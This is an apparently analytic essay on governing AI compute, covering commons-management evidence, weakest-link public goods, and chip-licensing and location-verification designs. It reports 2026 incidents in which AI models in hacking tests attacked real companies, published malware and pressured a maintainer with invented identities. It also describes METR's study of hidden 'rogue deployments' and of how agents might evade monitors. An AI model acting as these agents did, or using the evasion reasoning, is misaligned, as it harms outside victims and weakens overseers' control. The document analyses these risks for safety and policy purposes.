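In 1990, Ostrom proposed eight design principles that long-lasting systems for managing shared resources seemed to have in common. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) checked these principles against 91 later studies. They also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures where the evidence allowed, and split three of the principles in two. Each row of the table covers one condition and includes only the cases with enough information about it.

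| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
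| Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties start small and grow | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| The government lets users organise themselves | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several layers of organisation share the work | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

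The last condition is the closest to polycentric governance, and the evidence for it is the weakest. If layers made no difference, chance would produce a pattern at least that strong about once in 15 tries. The evidence is much stronger for having monitors who answer to users. In one forest in Nepal, for instance, local households paid two guards and supervised their work. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, users had no say over them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

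These figures show which conditions accompany success, but they may overstate how much each condition contributes to it. Cox and colleagues relied on the original researchers' accounts, and a researcher who sees a fishery collapse may look harder for missing rules. Outcomes can also affect the conditions. A study of 95 Indian forests found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, probably because villagers hired them after seeing the damage.

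The review also describes failures in places that had several user groups or formal rules. On Chilika Lake in India, outsiders began competing with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and in 1999 the conflict led to four people being shot. The groups had no effective way to settle the dispute, so the national government had to step in. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, three communities had formal rules with graduated penalties, but only the one that enforced them strictly managed its forest well. Similarly, AI companies could all publish safety rules but differ in how strictly they enforce them.

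### Climate pledges without penalties

Climate policy is a closer comparison for AI than a village canal is, because emissions harm people all over the world and each polluter bears only a little of the damage. Elinor Ostrom hoped that cities, companies and countries would cut emissions without waiting for a global treaty, and would learn from each other.

*Exploring the Role of Businesses in Polycentric Climate Governance* (Tobin, Duit and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,568 businesses in a United Nations database of climate action. Almost four in five had made no pledges or only pledges whose progress nobody tracked. Of the rest, 1,158 had made a total of 1,663 tracked emissions-cutting pledges due before 2023, and they fully kept 62.7% of them.

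Businesses that belonged to more international climate initiatives achieved more of their promised emissions reductions, by about 4.5 percentage points per additional membership. These initiatives spread advice and sometimes monitor progress, but have no substantial way to punish failure. Their effect is uncertain because businesses that already meant to cut emissions may be more likely to join. All the businesses chose to be in the database, and nobody knows what they would have emitted otherwise.

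Kellner and colleagues looked for broader evidence and found 28 suitable empirical studies of polycentric climate policy, none of which examined the whole world. The studies indicate that national governments remain important because they provide money and enforce the law. They contain little information about how powerful members influence the rest. Future Earth's *Can bottom-up climate action save the day?* describes researchers as "surprisingly ignorant" of how much the new arrangements reduce emissions. Another study assessed thirteen international networks of cities and found that only a minority had committed to numerical emissions cuts, which were no more ambitious than those national governments had promised.

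Partial success still helps with the climate, because every tonne of emissions avoided reduces the damage, but it may not help with AI. If ten developers each promised not to use a dangerous training method, and each independently had the same 62.7% probability of keeping the promise as in the climate pledges, the chance that all ten would keep it would be about 1%.

### When the weakest participant decides

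Imagine an island where each landowner builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. A storm floods the whole island through the lowest stretch, no matter how high the other walls are. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, used this kind of case to show that public goods, which benefit everyone in a group, don't all depend on effort in the same way. If xᵢ is the effort of participant i, the amount of protection X that everyone gets may be:

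- the total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N
- the effort of the weakest participant: X = the smallest xᵢ
- the best single effort: X = the largest xᵢ

The economist Scott Barrett later applied the distinction to global problems. Cutting emissions depends on the combined effort of all countries. Eradicating smallpox depended on the last country where people still caught it, and deflecting an asteroid would take only one country with a good enough rocket.

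The threats from AI differ in the same way.

| Threat | What protection depends on | Effect of adding centres without shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless developer | The least careful developer | Less protection |
| Escape | The least watchful chip owner | Less protection |
| Takeover from inside | The least secure developer, if its compute is enough for a disaster | Less protection, unless the AI also has to overcome the other developers |
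| Human capture | How many centres hold out | More protection, if the captor needs most of them |
| Gradual loss of influence | Roughly the total effort, because each institution that can still work without AI preserves some human control | Unclear |

Human capture doesn't fit any of Hirshleifer's three types. A captor who needs six companies out of ten will pick the six that resist least, so the outcome depends on the most resistant of those six. One unusually brave or corrupt company isn't enough to decide it.

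Inventing a defence, such as a way to detect escaped copies of a model, is a best-effort problem, meaning that one success is enough if the inventor shares it. Having more developers makes a good defence more likely, but it also makes a very careless developer more likely. Suppose each developer gets one random score from 0 to 10 for care and another for skill at inventing defences. With N developers, the lowest care score averages 10/(N + 1), and the highest skill score averages 10N/(N + 1). Going from 4 developers to 99 lowers the average lowest care score from 2 to 0.1, but raises the average highest skill score only from 8 to 9.9. If the developers had to share a fixed stock of chips, even the best of them might get worse at inventing defences, because none would have enough compute to do the research.

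In theory, people should be most tempted to leave the work to others when the outcome depends on the best single effort, and least tempted when it depends on the weakest, because then nobody else can make up for their neglect. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in laboratory experiments. Governments might therefore have to pay for defensive research that every company hopes another will do.

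The result for weakest-participant problems is more encouraging, but it assumes that participants know their own neglect will hurt them. A developer that thinks its model is safe has no such reason to hold back, as in the unilateralist's curse. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that when the weakest participants matter most, countries can design agreements that improve protection without an outside enforcer. Its basic model assumes identical countries, whereas AI developers differ in how much they could gain from breaking an agreement.

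Having many developers is much less dangerous when a common authority's inspectors can force all of them to meet a minimum standard, because adding a developer then doesn't lower protection below that standard.

### From fisheries to AI models

In most of the successful cases, people managed a local resource that they could see and would suffer from losing. For example, a village that cuts down its forest has no firewood the next year. AI is different because the developer of a dangerous model might earn a fortune from it while people in every country bear the risk.

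This difference complicates the best-supported principle in the review, that monitors should answer to the users of a resource. In a fishery, the users are mostly the same people who would be harmed, so monitors who answer to the users also answer to the potential victims. In AI, the companies that use the chips are only a tiny part of the public at risk. An auditor chosen and paid by those companies would satisfy the principle but would not answer to most of the people who could be harmed.

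Graduated penalties also transfer poorly to AI. A farmer who takes too much water can pay a small fine and do better next year. But if a developer's first offence is releasing a catastrophically dangerous model, a harsher penalty for the next offence may come too late to help. Small penalties could still work for earlier, less harmful violations, such as failing to report a large training run.

Other principles are easier to apply to AI compute. A chip registry like the one Rahman recommends would make clear who may use large amounts of compute, and checks on where chips are located would help with monitoring. But registries and inspections need some central body, and a developer they don't cover could still be the weakest participant.

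The number of participants matters too. In laboratory experiments on shared resources, people who couldn't talk to each other and didn't know each other's reputations took far too much. Groups that could talk and choose their own penalties reached about 90% of the best possible result. The heads of five leading developers could meet and learn who keeps promises, whereas members of Long's network could be anonymous and leave at any time. So even the evidence most favourable to self-government supports having a few well-known centres more than it supports having thousands of unknown ones.

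Cox and colleagues could not test whether the principles work at larger scales, because they studied only communities. They think several could apply more widely, including fair sharing of costs and ways to settle disputes. But they warn that different problems need different institutions, even when they look alike. For example, they say tradable permits may work less well for carbon dioxide than for sulphur dioxide, although both are air pollutants.

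### Whether AI authorities could check one another

Supporters of polycentric AI governance reply that a single authority is a weak point. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) argues against leaving oversight to "a single fragile layer" and would divide it among developers, the organisations that use their models, regulators and the public. If a developer's tests missed a fault, a regulator or a hospital using the model might still catch it.

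How well oversight by several regulators works depends on whether a developer needs approval from all of them or only one. Suppose three regulators each have an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the developer needs all three approvals, the flaw gets through 0.8% of the time. If it can go to whichever country approves the model, the flaw gets through 49% of the time, compared with 20% under a single regulator. The 0.8% would rise if all three relied on the same tests or the same AI evaluator.

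*From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives two further reasons to have several centres of authority. They can try different rules and find out sooner what works, and anyone trying to capture control has to overcome more bodies that can block the attempt. Trying different rules makes sense when people can see and reverse mistakes. For example, one country could let AI decide benefit claims while another forbids it, and both could compare the results before they came to depend on the system. Such experiments make little sense for the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe everywhere. Having more bodies that can block capture may also make it harder to shut down an AI system, since they may be able to block that too.

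*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies on local knowledge, as Ostrom often did. It argues that central planners fail when they ignore what local people know, and that a system with distributed decision rights can succeed where a single planning centre can't. This argument is convincing for the use of AI in a particular school or court, but less so for dangerous abilities. A model that can design a pathogen can do so wherever it runs, and the people best able to test for this ability may be a few specialists.

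Barnett, by contrast, argues for keeping compute concentrated and traceable. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) takes an intermediate position, favouring many centres with overlapping powers, which can back each other up and try different approaches. But it calls for countries to coordinate on existential risks and on preventing catastrophic concentrations of power. This resembles the division of labour in American policing. Many bodies could oversee how people use AI, while a few shared ones track chips and set limits on the most dangerous training.

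Researchers have begun to study whether AI systems would form several centres by themselves. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) simulates AI agents that can set up governing centres, compete for members and leave a centre that exploits them. The researchers count a period as polycentric if at least two centres of workable size exist at once. Members can escape a bad centre by leaving, much as dissatisfied residents of an American city can move to the next town. Leaving wouldn't protect people from a reckless developer, because they would be in danger whether or not they were its customers.

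Even with many centres, the question of who controls the shared rules remains. Kellner and colleagues note that whoever designs those rules holds considerable power, and that in most cases only states and their courts can legitimately enforce them. A president seeking control of ten AI companies might therefore find it easier to take over the agency that regulates them all than to take over each company.

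## AI incidents on compute that one company controls

Barnett's case for keeping AI compute in a few hands assumes that somebody watches what runs on it and can stop it. In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The testers could have halted the tests at any time, but in most cases they didn't, because they didn't know anything was wrong.

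### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic started checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day.

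In each test, a model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional company's computers. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking by Anthropic's public models, because the tests were meant to measure everything the models could do.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It took login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs where it attacked this company, the model recognised that its target was real and kept going.

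Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the company as real and stopped without being told to. Anthropic's fuller assessment, published in September, suggests that the model may have stopped by luck, because it usually kept attacking when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript.

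The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic missed it in its first search and found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is carrying out an independent investigation.

Anthropic controlled its models and servers, but it did not end any of these attacks. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody interrupted it. PyPI's own security software removed the malicious package. Anthropic reached two of the first three victims before it published its July report, and neither had noticed the break-in. The earliest of the first three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January incident for about seven.

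Controlling the compute helped Anthropic much more once it knew what to look for. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it saw the first signs of trouble. After finding the fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is fairly reassuring, although Claude might share a blind spot with the models it was reviewing.

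### One testing firm and several developers

One outside firm, Irregular, had built all four of Anthropic's tests, and other developers used the firm too. Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had broken into another organisation's system during a test by Irregular. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a set-up error that let the model reach the internet, and that it promised a report once it had finished investigating.

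Google's case came out later. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, again in a test that Irregular ran. The model stopped when it identified the companies as real. Irregular says the developers concerned were told in late July, about two months after the break-ins. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on 18 September.

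OpenAI's models also broke into outside organisations while Irregular was testing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). So four developers with separate chips and separate managers had the same kind of failure because they used the same supplier. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that internet access was open by mistake and says it has fixed the problems.

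A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards. Even concentrated compute, then, may not have one party in charge. A developer may control every copy of its model while another company controls what those copies can connect to, and each may assume that the other has checked the connection.

Hugging Face did better than the victims Anthropic reached. Its security team detected the intrusion independently and began containing it before OpenAI disclosed it, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic's search. It therefore helped that several organisations watched their own systems and published what they found, even though all the models involved came from a few large companies.

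### Three days to notice and an hour to stop

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

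In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the test itself, and says this could have caught the behaviour sooner. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

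| Models | When the activity began | When the people responsible found out | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | The run finished |
| Three other Claude models | April at the earliest | 24 July | The runs finished, or the model stopped itself |
| Gemini | May | Late July | The model stopped itself |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | 25 July | 28 July | AISI shut down the runs |

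AISI's case is the only one in the table where people used their control of the machines to stop an agent that was still working. Anthropic could have done the same if something had alerted it.

### Unauthorised deployments inside AI companies

The hacking tests ran in environments separate from the developers' most sensitive systems. Agents that help a company's own engineers are closer to its main stock of chips. A misaligned agent might start extra copies of itself on those chips, an early stage of a takeover from inside the company.

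METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its assessment of this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored them. It asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether safeguards would stop them. The evidence included six sets of benchmark tests, eight open-ended challenges and incidents that the companies had reported privately. One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in its monitoring.

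METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a transcript from a careers advice organisation, points out that developers usually limit the compute a model gets for a task and reward it for appearing to succeed. Extra compute would make success more likely, so an agent could have a motive for a rogue deployment without wanting power. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

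The deployment at Anthropic that METR's researcher had in mind was big enough to run about one copy of a frontier model. If one copy needs 32 H100s, as the largest models might, it would use about 1/50,000 of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which is too little to notice from the electricity bill.

METR did not think that agents could hide a large deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a priority. Using chips leaves traces in cloud logs, bills, network records and the transcripts of the agents' own work. Investigators can compare these records, so an agent trying to stay hidden has to make them all agree. If there were ten kinds of record, and an agent had an independent 80% chance of keeping each one free of contradictions, it would succeed with all ten about 11% of the time.

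The agents also made obvious mistakes when they tried to avoid attention. When METR's researcher gave Anthropic's best internal models a list of good and bad strategies, the models could barely tell them apart. The researcher estimated that a misaligned model doing anything substantial would be caught within days, or weeks at most. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a model would also need a second person's approval to access the weights, which makes it harder to turn a small deployment into an escape.

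Part of this protection comes from concentration, because one company holds all the records and can order a search of every machine. But it works only after somebody becomes suspicious, and the break-ins show that this can take months. The researcher, acting in place of a model, could disable or fool Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought doing the same would be very hard for the models of the time, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

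METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months. Its conclusion is about the models of early 2026, and the leading developers have since released stronger ones. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that in October METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since widened the monitoring's coverage.

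### Compute that somebody could monitor and compute that somebody does

Concentration gives a company the means to monitor its compute, but the company still has to use them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the spring the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But the company admits that this effort "missed" evaluations, especially those that other firms ran. It watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

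Sampling is a weak way to find rare events. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. A company that checks a random 1% of its runs, and recognises every break-in it sees, has about a 7% chance of catching at least one of the seven. Checking 10% raises the chance to 52%. A small owner might read everything its few agents do, while a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts has to rely on software.

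Monitoring software can be wrong too. When Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents, the new ones that watch a model live and can block its actions caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which checks a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the victims as simulated. Anthropic's staff also made mistakes when reviewing warnings. In some cases, they dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which kept those tasks in use for longer.

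When a company notices a problem, it can act on all of its compute at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that OpenAI's staff were using on a limited basis. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks after the July incidents and added live blocking. If a thousand owners ran their own copies, each would have to decide to take such steps.

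A single developer can also replace the model. In a simulated version of one of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. The developer can replace the model because it controls the weights, so spreading the chips over many sites would not remove this advantage, but making the weights public would, wherever the chips were.

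This control doesn't extend to the rest of the internet. If Anthropic had cut power to every chip it uses while the PyPI package was online, the package would have stayed there, and more systems could have installed it. A shutdown also wouldn't restore the records that Opus 4.7 deleted from its victim's system. At AISI, one agent left public messages and instructions for others working on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI needed help from GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left.

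Stopping the machines did at least stop the agents, because none of them had copied itself elsewhere, as models have done in replication tests.

### What there is to compare with

After each of these incidents, regulators and other outsiders knew which company to question. Anthropic could search its own transcripts, notify victims and give METR access to its staff. If the compute had a thousand owners, investigators would first have to find out whose chips the agent had used. Some owners would have kept no transcripts, and others might refuse to share them.

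This also makes a fair comparison impossible for now. Decentralised compute has no similar set of incident reports, and the lack of reports doesn't mean that nothing happened. Two of Anthropic's victims did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them. If the same model had run on a small owner's chips, perhaps nobody would have told them. Large companies may look worse partly because they searched for incidents.

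The companies may also look better than they should, because they wrote most of the accounts themselves. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they explained away evidence that the internet was real and took reckless actions to finish their tasks. METR's investigation was to run for at least eight weeks and could change the account again.

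Fewer than a dozen cases are covered here, and nearly all come from hacking tests with the usual filters off, so they can't show how often models fail in ordinary use. They show that well-funded developers, each with full control over its own models, can overlook serious misbehaviour for months. It is unknown whether small owners would overlook more of it. To find out, researchers would need many small owners who run equally capable agents, keep complete transcripts and let an outsider search them.

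## Designs that divide authority over compute without scattering the hardware

A company that controls all its own chips can overlook an intruder for months, and if its managers don't want to stop a model, outsiders may be unable to make them. Several researchers therefore propose leaving AI chips in a few large buildings, where governments can find them, but requiring several parties' consent to run them, so that no company, president or AI could do so alone.

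### How many parties should be able to stop the chips

Under threshold authorisation, an action needs the approval of a set number of key holders. For example, five bodies could each hold a secret key, and the chips in a large data centre would run for another week only if enough of the five signed a permission. If any k of the five can stop the chips by refusing to sign, running them takes 6 − k signatures.

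A holder can fail by refusing to sign when nothing is wrong, perhaps because it has lost its key or wants a political favour. It can also fail by signing during a real emergency because it missed the warning or didn't believe it. The table assumes that each holder has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing in any week and a 10% chance of wrongly signing in any emergency, and that holders fail independently. Nobody has measured the real chances.

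| Refusals that stop the chips (k) | Signatures needed to run | Wrongful stops | Chance of failing to stop in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 a year | 0.001% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 in 5 years | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 250 years | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 24,000 years | 8% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 6 million years | 41% |

The best k depends on how bad each kind of failure is. If a real emergency came once in 20 years, letting two holders stop the chips would be better than requiring three as long as a failed stop was more than about 480 times as harmful as a wrongful one. A ratio that high seems plausible if the emergency is an AI takeover and most wrongful stops end a few hours later, when a late signature arrives. It is less plausible if hospitals can't work without the chips.

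Adding holders doesn't help with mistakes they all share. If all five rely on one warning system that misses 5% of emergencies, no choice of k can bring the chance of failing to stop much below 5%.

With weekly permissions, the chips keep running for an average of three and a half days after holders decide to refuse. The agents in AISI's hacking test completed all their actions in about three days. Daily permissions would cut the average wait to 12 hours, but if each signing carried the same 2% risk, the rule with k = 2 would cause 1.4 wrongful stops a year instead of one every five years. A separate stop order could work immediately, with the expiring permission as a fallback if somebody blocks the order.

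### Chips that run out of permission

Ordinary software can't enforce such a rule against the owner of the chips, who could simply replace the software. The chip itself has to check the permission. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways to build rules into or around AI hardware. The most detailed design for an off-switch, by the researcher James Petrie, works roughly like this:

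1. A small security circuit on the chip holds an allowance, which falls as the chip works.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authority.
3. The authority signs the number with its secret key and returns it as a new licence.
4. The circuit checks the signature against a public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The manufacturer has built this key permanently into the chip.
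5. If no valid licence arrives, the allowance reaches zero, and the circuit blocks a piece of logic that the chip needs in order to calculate correctly.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on each chip, so disabling a few would achieve nothing. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that the circuits will need more transistors than this once engineers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

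A milder version, which RAND calls offline licensing, would slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. There is a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock later. At the reduced speed, 100,000 chips would still do the work of 1,000 normal ones, which is too little for most frontier training but enough to run a finished model.

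Petrie and colleagues have also proposed a separate guarantee processor, which would share a sealed case with the AI chip and handle all the data going in or out. It could count calculations, record which data a developer used for training, and refuse to pass data on without a licence. If somebody broke into the case, it would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. One sealed case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but a single flaw in it could defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

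Any of these designs could have one authority or many. For the guarantee processor, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence should require approval from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, made a similar proposal in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous too quickly. Industrial-scale AI hardware would include a chip that lets the hardware run only with new signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The scheme would exempt consumer devices, so it wouldn't stop an AI that had spread to TV boxes.

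All three bodies would have to sign, so any one of them could stop the hardware. With the error rates assumed above, this rule would fail in only 0.1% of emergencies but cause about three wrongful stops a year. If two of the three signatures were enough, there would be one wrongful stop in 16 years, but it would fail in 2.8% of emergencies.

The same signatures would work on every machine, so the three bodies couldn't license one without licensing all the others. This addresses the danger that a government might close its rivals' data centres on a safety pretext and leave a loyal company running, because a body that refused to sign would stop its friends' chips too. But the bodies would probably hesitate to use the scheme against a single reckless company, since doing so would also stop everybody else. They would still need ordinary court orders and power cuts for smaller cases.

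Buterin's shared signature is hard to combine with the random number in Petrie's design, because a signature that works on every chip can't depend on a number that only one chip generated. Without that number, an owner could leave some chips switched off, save a year of weekly signatures, and use them to run the chips for a year after the signing stopped. A clock inside each chip would prevent this if the owner couldn't tamper with it. With the random number, the authority could choose which chips to license, and therefore which owners to exempt from a shutdown.

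### What nuclear weapons show about shared keys

Armed forces have used divided controls on nuclear weapons for more than sixty years. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. In the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to act at the same moment, at controls too far apart for one person to reach both. Five of these two-officer crews share control of 50 missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said in 2016 that any two crews could launch all 50, so the other three couldn't prevent a launch by refusing the order.

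That is the row for k = 4 in the table, where two of the five are enough to act and it takes four to stop them. This suits a force that has to work after an attack has killed most of its crews. A data centre doesn't need to, so its designers could choose a much lower k.

Permissive action links are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, partly because allied troops held some of those weapons. The locks separated possession of a weapon from control over it, much as a licence would for a chip in a foreign data centre.

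The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the central problem of nuclear command the always/never dilemma: the weapons should always work when the president orders it and never at any other time. Every lock that prevents an unauthorised launch can also delay an authorised one. Chip licences involve the same conflict between preventing unauthorised use and allowing authorised use, and people who care mostly about one goal may undermine the other. Blair said that the Air Force kept the unlock code for Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nobody would lose time entering it, though the Air Force denies this. Data centre owners would have a similar reason to want a spare key, because they would lose money every time a licence wrongly stopped their chips.

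Operators of AI chips might have even more reason to resist locks than operators of nuclear weapons, because chips earn money only while they run. A nuclear weapon sits idle, so a lock on it interferes with almost nothing on an ordinary day. Nobody is publicly known to have detonated a nuclear weapon without authority, but many weapons had no coded locks, so that record can't show how much the locks contributed.

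The two-person rule also divides only the execution of an order. In the United States, the president alone decides whether to launch, and the officers are supposed to obey. Five key holders who all answered to one president would offer little protection against that president. Choosing holders from rival governments makes collusion less likely, but rivals are more likely to refuse to sign during an unrelated dispute, and they could threaten refusal to extract concessions. With k = 2, a captor would have to coerce four of the five holders to run the chips, but a blackmailer could stop them with only two.

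### How much of this exists

In April 2026, Ansari rated the mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A "near-term" mechanism still needs engineering work but not fundamental research.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections, suspension of cloud customers, export controls | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
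| Off-switches, expiring licences and guarantee processors | Requires research and development |
| Signatures from several parties before a training run | Speculative |

The designs that would divide authority are the least mature. No one has built a prototype of a training run that needs several parties' cryptographic approval. The designers would have to decide who chooses the signatories, how the signatories store their keys, and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. The theorems on agreement provide no perfect solution to the last problem.

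Nvidia's H100, already on sale, has some of the features that on-chip controls would need. It has secret keys that Nvidia fuses in during manufacture, checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and can produce signed reports about its own state. But Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers from each other, not to resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and then another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, if they started now, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

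### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location checks are much further along. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be at most

d = 300,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

from the server. A reply within two milliseconds puts it within 300 kilometres. If a smuggler moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds. The smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can appear to be further from a server than it is, but not nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

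Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum and their delays vary, which limits how precisely the method can locate a chip. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing work at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not always enough to tell a data centre in Singapore from one just across the Malaysian border. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could also answer the location check from anywhere. Even when the method locates the chip correctly, it does not locate the user, who may be renting the chip from another continent.

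On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were five times as fast as an H100, together they would make up less than 3% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and only its two newest generations of chips can produce the signed reports that the tool uses.

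### What American law requires

As of 4 December 2026, no American law requires AI chips to verify their location, but one may soon. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Under the act, the Commerce Department would require companies to track the advanced AI chips they export, either by location or by checking inventories.

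The bill gives companies and officials a lot of leeway. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March, though the final text may differ. Under that version, the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could accept "periodic on-site audits" in place of location signals. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners who can predict an audit can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

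The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately called tracking feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, but its November announcement suggests that at least basic tracking is feasible.

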